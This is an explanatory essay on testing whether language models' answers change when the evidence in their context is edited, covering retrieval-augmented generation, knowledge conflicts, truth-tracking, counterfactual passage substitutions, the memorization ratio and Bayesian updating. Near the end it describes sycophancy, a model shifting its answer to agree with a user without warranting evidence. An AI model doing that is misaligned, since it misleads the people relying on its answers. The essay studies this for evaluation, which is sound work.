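# Testing Whether a Language Model's Claims Change When Its Evidence Changes

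## What it means for a claim to depend on evidence

A large language model is a program trained on an enormous body of writing to produce text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. People use it to answer questions, summarise documents and carry out tasks. Many of its answers are claims of fact, and a claim can be correct for reasons that have little to do with the evidence for it. The sentence may have appeared many times in the training data, or the model may have copied a string from the document it was given or agreed with something the user had just said. To tell these cases apart, researchers change the evidence, keep the question the same, and check whether the claim changes too.

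The procedure is easy to describe. Reading the result is harder, because the same change in an answer can have several causes.

### Two sources for an answer

*Parametric knowledge* is what a model learned in training and can state without being given a document. It is named after the model's parameters, the numerical weights that training adjusts and that stay fixed afterward. *Context* is everything the model receives when it is asked a question, including passages, tool results, images, and earlier turns of the conversation. Researchers measure parametric knowledge using *closed-book answers*, which the model gives without any supplied evidence.

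A language model's fixed weights go out of date, and they never contained a client's files or yesterday's news. Further training can add this knowledge, but it requires access to the weights and tends to damage abilities the model already had. Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) write in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* that, for these reasons, retrieval-augmented generation has become the default remedy. In this method, a search component finds relevant text in an outside collection, and the model answers using both the question and that text.

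The term goes back to Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. Their system cut Wikipedia into 21 million chunks of a hundred words and turned each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers. It did the same with the question, picked the chunks whose vectors matched best, and joined each one to the question before passing it to the model. In the simpler of their two versions, the probability of an answer y to a question x is a sum over the retrieved passages z:

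p(y | x) ≈ Σ p(z | x) · p(y | x, z)

The first factor is the search component's estimate of how relevant the passage is. The second is the model's probability of giving that answer when it has both the question and the passage, which also depends on the model's weights. If the weights favour one answer strongly enough, p(y | x, z) stays high for that answer whatever z contains. One advantage Lewis and colleagues claimed for the design is that the collection can be replaced as the world changes, without retraining the model. That works only if the model answers from the new passages.

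In early systems the designer fixed the sequence of steps, but in an agent, as Tang and colleagues describe it, the model chooses while running whether to search, what to search for and how often. This makes testing harder because an agent that receives a doctored page may search again and find the original, or may never search at all. The tester therefore has to control every tool result as well as the first passage.

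*Deciphering the Interplay of Parametric and Non-parametric Memory in Retrieval-augmented Language Models* (2024) separates two mechanisms, copying an answer from the retrieved text and recalling it from memorised knowledge. There are probably more, since a model can also take its answer from the user's opinion or compare the passage with other relevant information before answering.

### Kinds of conflict

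When a passage and the model's weights support the same answer, the answer doesn't show which one produced it. Testers therefore look for or create a *knowledge conflict*, in which two pieces of information contradict each other. *Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2024) classifies these conflicts by where the two pieces are located.

In a context-memory conflict, the supplied text contradicts the model's parametric knowledge. *Conflicts in Texts* (Liu and Roth, 2025) gives the example of a model that learned that Andy Jassy runs Amazon Web Services and then reads that Matt Garman took over in June 2024. Xu and colleagues trace such conflicts to two main causes: the facts have changed since training, or someone has put false information in the text. The model should give up what it learned in the first case and keep it in the second, but in both cases the input is a passage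 that contradicts what it learned. The subject matter offers some help in telling the cases apart, because a company may have changed its chief executive since training, but a person's birthplace doesn't change.

Two pieces of context can also conflict, as when two retrieved documents disagree or a document contradicts the user. Some of these disagreements are only apparent. In Liu and Roth's example, one page on George Washington describes the American president and another describes a jazz trombonist born in 1907. The model needs to ask which one the user means rather than weigh the pages against each other. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) concerns a newer kind of conflict, between an agent's stored memories and its skills, the procedures it has on file. The system loads those memories into the prompt as text, so this conflict is also between two pieces of context.

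Xu and colleagues also describe conflict within a model's weights, where the model answers the same question differently when the user rephrases it. This is a serious practical problem for a tester, because a closed-book answer that changes with the wording is a poor baseline. Even a stable answer is a baseline only for the model that gave it. A passage that contradicts what one model learned may agree with what another learned, so the tester has to select the conflict cases again for each model.

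### Nozick's two conditions

Philosophers have long asked a related question about how knowing something differs from happening to be right about it. In *Knowledge and Scepticism*, first published in 1981, Robert Nozick (1988) answered with two conditions on a true belief. The speaker would not believe the claim if it were false, and would believe it if it were true. Nozick says that a belief that meets both conditions "tracks the truth".

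Both statements are about what would happen in other circumstances fairly close to the actual ones. The first concerns the situation that would actually arise if the claim were false, so a far-fetched scenario in which the speaker goes wrong does not count against it.

Two of Nozick's cases show why the second condition is needed. In one, a person floats in a tank while scientists stimulate his brain, and they happen to make him believe that he is floating in a tank. If he were not in the tank, he would not believe it, so he meets the first condition. But the scientists could just as easily have made him believe the opposite. In the other case, which Nozick takes from Gilbert Harman, newspapers correctly report that a dictator has been killed and later print false denials. One reader keeps believing the truth only because he missed the denials, which would have convinced him like everyone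 else. A model that answers correctly only because its search missed a misleading article is lucky in much the same way.

*Truth-tracking* here means asserting something when it is true and not when it is false, across the different ways things could have been. For language models, "assert" is safer than "believe" because it leaves open whether models have beliefs and allows for a model asserting one thing while its internal activity favours another.

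A version by Roush (2012), in *Sensitivity and Closure*, comes closer to something a tester could count. It replaces the "if it were" statements with conditional probabilities, where b(p) stands for believing p:

P(not b(p) | p is false) > s and P(b(p) | p is true) > t

The thresholds s and t depend on how bad false positives and false negatives are for whoever is making the judgement. Every scenario in which p is false now counts in proportion to its probability. Roush gives the example of someone looking at a tree. It matters whether they would stop believing the tree was there if landscapers had removed it, but it hardly matters what they would believe if a cosmic ray had vaporised the tree and taken on its appearance. Likewise, when a passage is edited, a model's response to a plausible wrong date matters more than its response to an absurd one.

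According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge*, most epistemologists now reject Nozick's first condition as a requirement for knowledge. Their main objection is that it implies someone can know that he has hands without knowing that he is not the handless victim of a deceiving demon. Many prefer a related condition called *safety*, which requires the claim to be true in all nearby situations where the speaker believes it. Pritchard's *Generative AI is untrustworthy* applies safety to AI and argues that generative systems are an unsafe source of information. The objection to Nozick's condition matters little for tests of language models, because a tester can want claims to vary with the facts without holding that knowledge consists in this variation.

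### Changing the evidence without changing the world

Nozick's conditions concern what would happen if the fact were different, but a tester can rarely change the fact. For example, a tester can't change the year a bridge opened, only edit the page that gives the year.

Nozick observes that a belief connects to a fact through intermediate links, and that these links can be in place without the fact. He credits Fred Dretske with the condition that the reasons for a belief would not have obtained unless the fact had. This condition separates two connections to examine, from fact to evidence and from evidence to claim. Editing a passage tests the connection from evidence to claim. It does not test whether the passage would have been different had the fact been different, because the tester changes the passage independently of the fact.

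*Evidence sensitivity*, the degree to which a claim changes when the evidence for it changes, is necessary for truth-tracking but not sufficient. If a claim can depend on the fact only through a certain body of evidence, and would stay the same whatever that evidence was, then it would stay the same whatever the fact was. Sensitivity is not sufficient because the evidence itself may not depend on the fact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a traveller in the desert who sees a mirage where, by luck, there really is water. The traveller would stop believing in the water if the mirage disappeared, but would keep believing in it if the water disappeared and the mirage remained.

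"Evidence" here has to include the training text. A model that recites a date from memory may well track the truth about it, because if the event had happened in another year, the articles it trained on would have given that year and the model would have learned it. Editing the context will not reveal this dependence. Barrington's *Where Tracking Loses Traction* explains that Nozick revised his conditions to hold fixed the way the speaker comes to the belief. His reason was the case of a grandmother who can see that her visiting grandson is well, although her family would have told her he was well even if he were ill. She knows by looking, so what she would have believed by hearsay is irrelevant. Reading a passage and recalling from training are also different methods, and a tester who removes the passage may be switching the model from one to the other.

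In some settings, a tester can change the fact itself. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) contrasts a model that produces a plausible citation from textual pattern alone with one that writes a function, runs it, reads the error and revises the code. (The paper uses "truth-tracking" more loosely than Nozick does, to mean patterned support for getting things right.) A tester can put a real bug into the function and see whether the model still reports that the code works. For most questions about history, people or medicine, a tester can't change the fact in this way.

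### One question under five conditions

In an invented example, a tester asks a model what year the Varnholm Bridge opened. The true answer is 1931, and the model's closed-book answer is also 1931, which it learned from a few travel articles. In every condition the user says, "I think it was 1938." The supporting passage is an entry in the county's official register of bridges. For the swap, the tester changes the year in that entry to 1934. For the last condition, the tester keeps the altered sentence word for word but attributes it to an anonymous forum post.

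Four processes could produce the answer, each taken here in its pure form.

| Condition | Reciting from memory | Copying from the passage | Yielding to the speaker | Weighing the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting passage (register, 1931) | 1931 | 1931 | 1938 | 1931 |
| Same passage reworded | 1931 | 1931 | 1938 | 1931 |
| Answer swapped (register, 1934) | 1931 | 1934 | 1938 | 1934 |
| Passage removed | 1931 | Nothing to copy | 1938 | 1931, with less confidence |
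| Answer swapped by an unreliable source (forum post, 1934) | 1931 | 1934 | 1938 | 1931 |

When the supporting passage is present, three of the four processes give the correct answer, so an ordinary accuracy score cannot distinguish them. Rewording does not distinguish them either, but it serves as a control. Because rewording leaves the evidence the same, a model whose answer changes is reacting to the phrasing.

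The swap reveals reciting, but it does not distinguish copying from weighing, because both yield 1934. Running it on a thousand more questions of the same kind would not help. Removing the passage would identify a pure copier, which would have no answer to give, but real models are rarely pure. A model that copies when there is a passage and recites when there is none would answer 1931 after the removal, just as a weigher would.

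An unreliable source separates copying from weighing. When the 1934 date comes from a forum post, a model that copies still answers 1934 because the string is there, while a model that weighs evidence goes back to 1931. A model that recites also answers 1931, so the tester has to compare this result with the result of the swap in the register. Only a model that weighs evidence changes its answer to match the register but not the forum post.

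In this example, the user's year has to differ from both of the others. If the user had suggested 1934, yielding to the user would have looked the same as copying the register in the swap. The model's memory also has to be fairly weak. If it had learned 1931 from hundreds of independent records, a model that weighs evidence carefully might reasonably distrust the altered register, and a tester would score it as stubborn. A model could also pass by following a crude rule, such as accepting anything with an official label, without assessing the source.

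The weigher's answer to the swapped register is false, even though the weigher handles evidence best. The bridge still opened in 1931, and the weigher answers 1934 because somebody tampered with a good source. A tester who scored answers against the facts would mark the weigher wrong and the reciter right. The reason to prefer the weigher is that a reliable source is one whose contents would have been different if the facts had been different. By giving more weight to such sources, a model takes some account of the connection between fact and evidence, which the tester cannot vary directly.

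Researchers disagree about which of these responses a test should reward. Some think an answer should change with the passage, so a model succeeds when it gives the swapped answer. Others think a model should weigh evidence, following a good source and resisting a poor one even when both contain the same sentence. A third group thinks testers must also compare answers with the model's internal representations, usually with probes, which are small classifiers that predict a property such as truth from the model's activations. Sceptics distrust both answers and probes, because either may reflect patterns that usually accompany true statements rather than truth itself.

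## The view that an answer should change with the passage

Suppose a law firm connects a language model to its contract files and asks how much notice a tenant must give. The contract on file requires ninety days, while most similar contracts require thirty. If the model answers thirty, it has described contracts in general instead of the one the firm asked about. On the simplest view of what a test should measure, the model should answer ninety, and its answer should change to sixty if a tester changes the figure in the file to sixty.

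One reason for this standard is that the facts a model has memorised go out of date. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) gives the example of Argentina's men's football team, who were world champions from 2022 until Spain beat them in the 2026 final. A model trained before that final has memorised that Argentina are the champions, but it should answer Spain if the prompt includes the result.

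Errors are also easier to find in a system that follows its documents. Somebody can correct a passage for every later user if the model repeats a mistake from it. But when the model overrides the passage from memory, the user gets an answer that the attached document doesn't support, and there is no text to correct. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) similarly write in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* that such behaviour makes a system harder to interpret. On this view, whoever assembles the collection should decide which documents to trust, and the model should report what the documents contain.

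This view also has a practical advantage for testers. In a live system, a wrong answer can mean that the search component found a poor passage or that the model misused a good one. *FIDES* (2026), which compares methods for keeping models faithful to retrieved text, fixes which passage the model receives and then edits it, so the search component can't cause the error. The tester also doesn't need to know the true answer, because the edited passage determines the expected one.

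### Small edits that change the right answer

Researchers were editing evidence in this way before chatbots were common. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) addressed a weakness in ordinary test data. In one well-known dataset, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and the words "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" almost never appear in pairs where it does, so a model can score well by noticing such words. The researchers had experts make small edits to existing test items that change the right answer but leave most of the wording alone. The edited versions of an item form its *contrast set*. A model's *contrast consistency* is the share of sets for which it answers the original item and every edited version correctly.

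The team built contrast sets for ten datasets. On DROP, which tests reasoning about numbers in a paragraph, a leading model's score fell from 79.9 on the original items to 54.2 on the edited ones. The model got every item right in only 39% of sets. Harder questions don't fully explain the drop, because when members of the team took four of the tests themselves, their scores fell by less than seven points.

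Gardner and colleagues' most telling case comes from grammar. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the phrase beginning with "with" belongs to "talks". If the ending is changed to "with great urgency", the phrase belongs to "demanded". A parser that scores 95.7% on a standard benchmark got every attachment right in only 17.3% of the contrast sets built from such edits. It almost always attached the phrase to the same word whatever the phrase contained, which is a simple form of pattern completion. Gardner and colleagues warn that contrast sets have only "negative predictive power". Failing them shows that a model lacks the ability, but passing doesn't show that it has the ability, because it may still fail on an edit that wasn't tested.

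*Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence* (Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay, 2021) applied the idea directly to claims and their evidence. In fact verification, a classifier receives a claim and a sentence and decides whether the sentence supports the claim, refutes it or does neither. In an earlier dataset, FEVER, a model could do well using only the wording of the claims, without the evidence. To avoid this problem, Schuster and colleagues used Wikipedia's revision history, which contains many pairs of sentences that differ in one fact.

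Their annotators examined 304,671 revised sentences and found that 107,056 of the revisions changed a fact. For each of these, where possible, writers composed one claim that the old sentence supports and the new one refutes, and another for which the reverse holds. One revision raised the sales figure for Toyota's Prius cars from 4.7 million to 5.264 million. The old sentence refutes the claim that Prius sold more than five million, and the new one supports it. A classifier trained on FEVER changed its verdict in only 56% of contrastive cases. The figure rose to 86% when the training data also included the new pairs, which the team named VitaminC.

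These revisions have an advantage over most edited evidence. Somebody changed the Prius sentence because more cars had been sold, so the evidence depends on the facts, and the claim depends on the evidence. But the dataset also has 163,180 pairs that people wrote by rewriting sentences on request, and some of these are fictional. The claim that a president honoured Tom Hanks is true, but Schuster and colleagues want the classifier to call it false when the supplied sentence contradicts it. In this strictest form of the view, the correct label depends only on that sentence.

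### Replacing the answer in the passage

Longpre and colleagues turned the idea into an automated procedure that can run on thousands of questions. They worked mainly with T5, a family of text-generating models, and trained it to answer questions from a single retrieved passage. Most of the training used Natural Questions, a collection of questions people typed into Google, and some used NewsQA, a set of questions about news stories.

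The model first answers each question with the correct, original passage, and the testers keep only the questions it gets right. A program that recognises names then finds the answer in the passage and labels it as a person, date, number, organisation or location. The testers discard questions with any other kind of answer. Next, the program replaces every mention of the answer with something else, and the model gets the same question again. For example, one passage explains that the United States declared war on Germany in 1917. The edited version replaces Germany with Taiwan, but the model still answers "Germany" when asked whom the US fought in the First World War.

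The test measures different things depending on the replacement. Longpre and colleagues used four kinds of replacement and illustrate them with a passage about who guards the gates of heaven. They also read samples of the edited passages and judged whether the new answer fitted grammatically.

| Substitution | Saint Peter becomes | What it tests | Judged fluent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alias | Simon Peter | Whether another name for the same answer upsets the model | 86% |
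| Same type | Mary Quant | Whether the model follows a conflicting answer of the right kind | 84% |
| Type swap | The United Nations | Whether the model accepts nonsense | 16% |
| Popularity | John Wayne | Whether the fame of the replacement matters | 98% |

The alias substitution is a control because Simon Peter and Saint Peter are the same man, so either name is correct. The model still gave a third answer at least 15% of the time, so some of the disruption after a real conflict must come from the altered wording rather than the contradiction.

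The standard is harder to defend for type swaps, which replace the answer in the passage with one of a different type. On questions resembling those in training, when words replaced a number or a date, the model kept the original answer at least 83% of the time. Taken literally, the standard makes this a failure, but hardly anyone wants a model to answer "the United Nations" when asked how many people live in a town. Longpre and colleagues accept that a model may have good reason to doubt such a passage. The same-type swap is the fairer test because the new answer is at least the right type for the question.

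Even this swap produces some bad questions. When human graders looked for the answer in passages edited this way, they chose the substitute 82% of the time, compared with 91% for the correct answer in the original passages. A model that read as people do would still lose points, so poor editing explains some of the cases where a model seems to ignore the change.

After same-type swaps, the model trained on Natural Questions still gave the original answer up to about 20% of the time, and the model trained on NewsQA did so up to 75% of the time. The first model's rate of giving the substitute rarely exceeded 50%, and the second model's rate was much lower. Original answers persisted most on questions that the model had seen in training or that resembled them, where memory should be strongest. They also persisted more in larger models. On familiar questions, the share of memorised answers, by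 a measure explained below, rose from under 15% in a T5 model with 60 million parameters to at least 50% in one with 11 billion.

The quality of retrieval during training also mattered. Models trained on passages that often lacked the answer later relied more on memory, probably because they had learned that passages were of little help. When Longpre and colleagues added passages with swapped answers to the training data, the reliance on memory almost vanished. Accuracy on unedited NewsQA questions, which this model had never trained on, rose from 21.4% to 25.8%. This is the study's best evidence that the standard is worth training for, because the gain came on real passages. But accuracy on the old Natural Questions training items fell from 70.9% to 64.9%, presumably because memory had been helping there.

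This method is still in use. *Faithfulness-QA* (2026) draws replacements of the same type from a bank of 76,953 names, dates and other entities, and treats each replacement as the "faithful answer" that a model should learn to give.

### What the memorization ratio hides

Longpre and colleagues sum up a model's behaviour in the *memorization ratio*:

memorization ratio = original answers / (original answers + substitute answers)

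Suppose a model answers 100 questions after the swap and gives 20 original answers, 50 substitutes and 30 answers that are neither. Its ratio is 20/70, or about 0.29, which leaves out the 30 other answers. A model that gave 2 originals, 5 substitutes and 93 other answers would also get 0.29, although it would be useless. The context-following rate, the share of all conflict cases in which the model gives the document's answer, is 50% for the first model and 5% for the second.

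Longpre and colleagues examined 40 of these other answers from the same-type swaps. A fifth were the original or the substitute in a form that the strict matching had missed, such as "Amsterdam" for "New Amsterdam". Nearly half were made up and appeared nowhere in the passage. For example, after an edit that made "El Pollo Loco" mean "Chile" instead of "The Crazy Chicken", the model answered "the oiled bird". The model gave neither the answer it had memorized nor the one in the passage, and the ratio doesn't count such answers.

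A low ratio can also come from a model's design. Longpre and colleagues tested an extractive model, which can only select a stretch of text from the passage. The original answer was no longer in the passage, so the ratio was close to zero. Yet at least 15% of the time, and 27% on NewsQA, the model gave a wrong answer that was neither the original nor its replacement.

The ratio also means little unless the model had memorised the original answer. Longpre and colleagues chose questions that the model answered correctly with the passage in view, so it may have read some of the answers there without having memorised them. Fouilhé and colleagues gave 31 models short prompts that stated a falsehood, such as that London is the capital of Poland, and then asked about the same fact. When the questions were about who wrote a book, the smaller models almost never gave the memorised answer. The GPT-2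 models and the Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters couldn't name any of the writers even without the false statement, so they had followed the context because they didn't know the answer, and their results could easily be mistaken for close attention to context. The test should therefore include a closed-book check that the model knows the original answer.

### Testing newer models

T5 dates from 2019, and Longpre and colleagues had trained it for this one task, so their percentages shouldn't be taken to describe current assistants. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) cites later work in which models follow a conflicting document when it is the only one they see. The effect of size has persisted, with larger models tending to give the memorised answer more often across the 31 models and six kinds of fact that Fouilhé and colleagues tested. But rewording the question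 could change a single model's reliance on memory by tens of percentage points, so a result from one wording is weak evidence about the model's general behaviour.

The prompt's instructions also affect how often the answer changes. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RAG-Stress*, tested fifteen systems, each only on questions it had answered correctly without the passage. They edited one statement in the passage to support a wrong answer of the same type as the correct one. One prompt made the documents the primary source of truth even where they appeared mistaken, and the other let the model's own knowledge override them. On trivia questions, averaged over three positions of the answer in the text, GPT-5.6 gave the edited answer about 20% of the time under the first prompt and 8% under the second, and Claude Opus 4.6 did so 16% and 6% of the time. Four smaller systems trained to use search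 averaged 48% and 38%.

Zhou and colleagues call this figure the *misleading rate* and treat it as harm, because each edited answer replaces one that the model had right. Someone who thinks answers should follow the passage would instead treat a low rate as the failure. The prompt told GPT-5.6 to put the documents first, but the model failed to give their answer about four times in five. Only the first instruction tests this standard, since the second allows a model to keep its own answer. The edit also changed less of the passage than the one Longpre and colleagues made. They replaced every mention of the answer, whereas a passage with one altered statement may still contain clues to the original.

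### Measuring how far an answer moves

Sorting answers into original and substitute misses a good deal. A passage may cut the probability of the memorised answer from 95% to 55%, and the model will still give that answer. A finer measure compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the two candidates:

log P(original) − log P(edited)

The difference is positive when the model favours the original value and negative when it favours the edited one. *Search From the Start* (Ponkshe, Je and colleagues, 2026) used this measure to compare two ways of training a model from scratch. Its own method, search-native pretraining, inserts search queries and retrieved results into ordinary training documents, so that the model practises using evidence from the beginning. The comparison models were trained on plain text with about the same amount of computing. Both kinds of model then had the same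 further training in how to search.

The test used 1,000 facts from the training documents. For Albert Einstein's birth year, for example, the candidates were 1879 and a false 1889, and the model saw no evidence, evidence for the true year or evidence edited to support the false one. These are the average differences for the models with 1.4 billion parameters:

| Evidence supplied | Plain pretraining | Search-native pretraining |
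|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Supports the original value | 0.35 | 0.82 |
| Supports the edited value | −0.82 | −1.47 |

With natural logarithms, a difference of −1.47 means that the edited value is about 4.3 times as probable as the original. Compared with no evidence, edited evidence shifted the search-native model's preference by 1.68 and the plain model's by 1.07. The search-native model's preference also shifted more than the plain model's when the evidence was true, so it wasn't just easier to mislead. At 400 million and 3.3 billion parameters, the search-native models again responded more strongly to edited evidence.

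This advantage appeared only after the further training. Before that, the two kinds of model responded about equally to edited evidence at the two smaller sizes, and the plain model responded more at 3.3 billion parameters. The result supports combining early and late practice with search, but doesn't show that early practice is enough by itself. The measure also has a limitation similar to that of the memorization ratio. It compares two values and ignores every other answer, so a model could give 1889 a much higher probability than 1879 while giving 1905 a higher probability than either.

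Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, take all possible answers into account. They object that the memorization ratio gives one number for a whole model, even though some passages are more convincing than others and a model's answers about some subjects are harder to change. If a prompt says that Harry hugged Voldemort and asks how friendly they are, a model that has learned the Harry Potter books has a lot of prior knowledge that conflicts with the sentence, but it has almost none if the prompt says that Susie hugged Alia.

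Their *persuasion score* measures how much one context c changes the probabilities of the answers a to a question q:

ψ(c, q) = Σ p(a | c, q) · log [ p(a | c, q) / p(a | q) ]

Here p(a | q) is the probability of the answer averaged over the contexts that might have come with the question. The score is zero when the context leaves these probabilities unchanged. For the invented Varnholm Bridge, a model might normally give 1931 a probability of 0.9 and 1934 a probability of 0.1. If an altered register entry changes these to 0.2 and 0.8, the entry's persuasion score is 0.2 · log(0.2/0.9) + 0.8 · log(0.8/0.1), or about 1.36. A supporting entry that raises 1931 to 0.99 scores only 0.07, because the model was already nearly sure.

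The *susceptibility score* belongs to the question. It is the average persuasion score over all contexts, weighted by how likely each one is:

χ(q) = Σ p(c) · ψ(c, q)

This is the mutual information between context and answer, or how much knowing the context reduces uncertainty about the model's answer. A score of zero means that the model's answer does not depend on the context.

Du and colleagues calculated both scores for six Pythia models on 122 kinds of question, such as the capital or official language of a place, using real and invented entities. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, real entities were significantly less susceptible than invented ones for 73 of the 122 kinds when the question was open-ended. A test built from famous people and capital cities will therefore tend to make a model look less responsive to context than one built from obscure subjects. Contexts that mentioned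 the entity were nearly always more persuasive than those that didn't.

Neither score records the direction of a change. A garbled passage that spread the model's probability over several wrong answers could score as highly as a clear one that moved it to the stated answer. Du and colleagues tested this on open-ended questions. For 59% of the kinds of question, contexts whose answer the model repeated had significantly higher persuasion scores than the others. This gives the score some support, but the score is a poor substitute for looking at the answers. To save computation, they also used only the probability of the next piece of text, so two answers that begin alike, such as New York and New Delhi, can be hard to tell apart.

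### Four versions of the evidence for one question

Swapping the answer in a passage shows how a model responds to one kind of change. In *EviScope*, Deswal (2026) asks each question with four versions of the evidence and requires a suitable response to every one. In an example about the year of the Sichuan earthquake, the *sufficient* version includes a passage that dates it to 2008, and the model should answer 2008 and cite the passage. The *noisy* version adds unrelated passages about *To Kill a Mockingbird* and Beyoncé, which should not change the answer. The *insufficient* version has only the unrelated passages, so the model should decline to answer. (Other testers similarly ask about an image they have withheld.) The *conflicting* version includes the original passage and one that dates the earthquake to 2010, and the model should report the conflict.

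The main score is *quartet consistency*, which gives credit for a question only if the model handles all four versions correctly:

QCS = (1/N) · Σ 1[Sᵢ ∧ Nᵢ ∧ Iᵢ ∧ Cᵢ]

N is the number of questions. The letters in the brackets stand for success on the sufficient, noisy, insufficient and conflicting versions of question i, and the bracket counts as 1 if all four hold and 0 otherwise. This score applies contrast consistency to evidence. A model that always answered 2008 and cited the right passage when it was there would succeed on two of the four versions, and one that always declined would succeed on one, so both would score zero.

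Deswal tested three models with two prompts. The plain prompt asked for an answer with citations and allowed the model to decline or report a conflict. The second told the model to first classify the evidence as answerable, insufficient or conflicting.

| Model | Prompt | Answer accuracy | Quartet consistency | Answered despite conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | Plain | 0.738 | 0.500 | 0.200 |
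| Qwen2.5 7B | Classify first | 0.738 | 0.150 | 0.100 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Plain | 0.700 | 0.375 | 0.275 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Classify first | 0.850 | 0.100 | 0.775 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Plain | 0.912 | 0.850 | 0.050 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Classify first | 0.912 | 0.875 | 0.050 |

Qwen's accuracy on the versions that have an answer was the same under both prompts, but its quartet consistency fell from 0.50 with the plain prompt to 0.15 when it had to classify the evidence first. The fall came from the insufficient version. Qwen declined to answer all 40 of these questions with the plain prompt but only 8 with the second. For most of the others it reported a conflict, although the passages didn't disagree about the answer, so the fall doesn't mean that Qwen had gone back to answering from memory. Llama's accuracy rose with the second prompt, but it answered more than three-quarters of the conflicting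 versions as though there were no contradiction.

Gemini 3.5 Flash did far better. It responded correctly to 94.4% of individual versions under either prompt, and it answered despite a contradiction in only 2 of 40 conflicting cases (5%). The test has 40 quartets, so each one changes the consistency score by 0.025, and Gemini's two consistency scores differ by a single quartet. The fall in Qwen's score is much too large for a single quartet to explain. Fifteen quartets went from success to failure under the second prompt, and only one went from failure to success.

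Deswal never replaces the 2008 passage with the 2010 one, so the test can't show whether a model would give the false date if no other passage contradicted it. The passages also don't indicate who wrote them or when. The model has to report every contradiction as unresolved, even those that a reader who knew the sources could settle.

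## The view that evidence should be weighed, not simply followed

The law firm in the last section has good reason to want its model to follow the contract on file, because the contract determines what the tenant agreed to, but most documents are much less conclusive. For example, a web page about the maximum dose of a medicine may contain a typing error or a deliberate lie, and a model that follows every document will repeat it. On the view this section considers, that is a fault, and a model should change its confidence by as much as the evidence warrants, given what it already had reason to believe and how reliable the source is.

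This view makes scoring harder because it requires a standard for how much an answer should change. For example, whether GPT-5.6's rate of about 20% in Zhou and colleagues' test is good or bad depends on how convincing the edited statements should have been.

### Bayes' rule

The usual standard is Bayes' rule. For a claim H and evidence E, its odds form is:

P(H | E) / P(not H | E) = [P(H) / P(not H)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | not H)]

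The left side is the posterior odds, which are the odds on the claim after seeing the evidence. They equal the prior odds, the odds before seeing it, multiplied by the *likelihood ratio*. This ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false.

Suppose the fictional Varnholm Bridge opened in either 1931 or 1934, and a model starts with a probability of 0.8 for 1931, or odds of 4 to 1. It then reads a newspaper article that gives 1934. If such an article is four times as likely when the true year is 1934 as when it is 1931, the odds become 4 × 1/4 = 1, and the probability of 1931 falls to 0.5. An entry in the county register deserves more weight. If the model reads that instead, and it is sixteen times as likely when the true year is 1934, the odds become 4 × 1/16 = 1/4, and the probability falls to 0.2. A forum post that is only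 twice as likely would leave odds of 2 to 1, or a probability of 0.67. Only the register entry should change the model's answer to 1934.

The prior matters as much as the source. A model that starts with a probability of 0.99 for 1931 should still give it about 0.86 after reading the register, so keeping its answer would be correct. A repeated claim matters only if it brings new information. A second newspaper that checked the date for itself would multiply the odds by another 1/4, but a reprint of the first article should leave them unchanged.

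### Comparing a reported posterior with a computed one

To test a model against this rule, researchers obtain its prior, its two likelihoods and the posterior it reports after reading the evidence. They then compare the reported posterior with the one computed from the prior and likelihoods. Suppose a model gives a claim a probability of 0.8, and gives the evidence a probability of 0.1 if the claim is true and 0.4 if it is false. The computed posterior is 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.08) = 0.5, so a model that reports 0.7 has lowered its probability too little.

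This comparison checks whether a model's numbers are consistent with each other. A model that wrongly rated forum posts and registers as equally reliable could pass, as long as its updates matched that rating.

*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2025) measures the probabilities that a model assigns to pieces of text, rather than asking the model to state numbers. In an example conversation about literature, the prior is the probability that "My favourite author is" continues with "Jane Austen". The likelihood is the probability that a speaker who has already named Austen then expresses a preference for reading "social observers". The posterior is the probability that the speaker names Austen after expressing that preference. A language model computes each of these probabilities from a different text, and nothing in its design forces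 them to be consistent with one another.

Because the list of possible authors has no end, the team compared two at a time, c₁ and c₂, given evidence x:

expected update = log [P(x | c₁) / P(x | c₂)]

observed update = log [P(c₁ | x) / P(c₂ | x)] − log [P(c₁) / P(c₂)]

The *Bayesian Coherence Coefficient* is the correlation between the two updates over 6,460 combinations of authors (or other options), evidence and earlier conversation. It ranged from 0.48 for a GPT-2 model with 140 million parameters to 0.74 for a Qwen 2.5 model with nearly 15 billion. Across five families of models, the coefficient's correlation with the logarithm of model size was 0.906.

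A correlation ignores how large the updates are, so a model that always moved a third as far as it should would still score 1. The slope of the line through the updates measures their size, and it should be 1, but it lay between 0.30 and 0.48 in ten models from the five families. A model with a slope of 0.5 would give 1931 a probability of 0.5 after seeing the register entry, instead of 0.2. The models may update more than their slopes suggest, since noise in the measured likelihoods would flatten the line even for a model that updated correctly. Imran and colleagues do not determine why the slopes are low.

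Moving too little can come from clinging to the prior or from discounting the evidence. Grether's model, which economists use to describe human judgement, gives each its own number:

log posterior odds = α · log prior odds + β · log likelihood ratio

A Bayesian has α and β both equal to 1. A person who neglects the prior has an α below 1, and one who underweights evidence has a β below 1. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (Cheng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) put this formula in prompts to make language models imitate different kinds of human decision-makers. Large models could follow it approximately, but small ones couldn't without further training.

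### When the evidence is somebody's word

An opinion can be evidence. If a nurse tells a model that a patient looks worse, the model may be right to rate the patient's condition as more serious. The change may also be *sycophancy*, which means changing an answer to agree with the user without evidence that warrants it. A tester who counts every shift toward the user's opinion as sycophancy will penalise some good reasoning.

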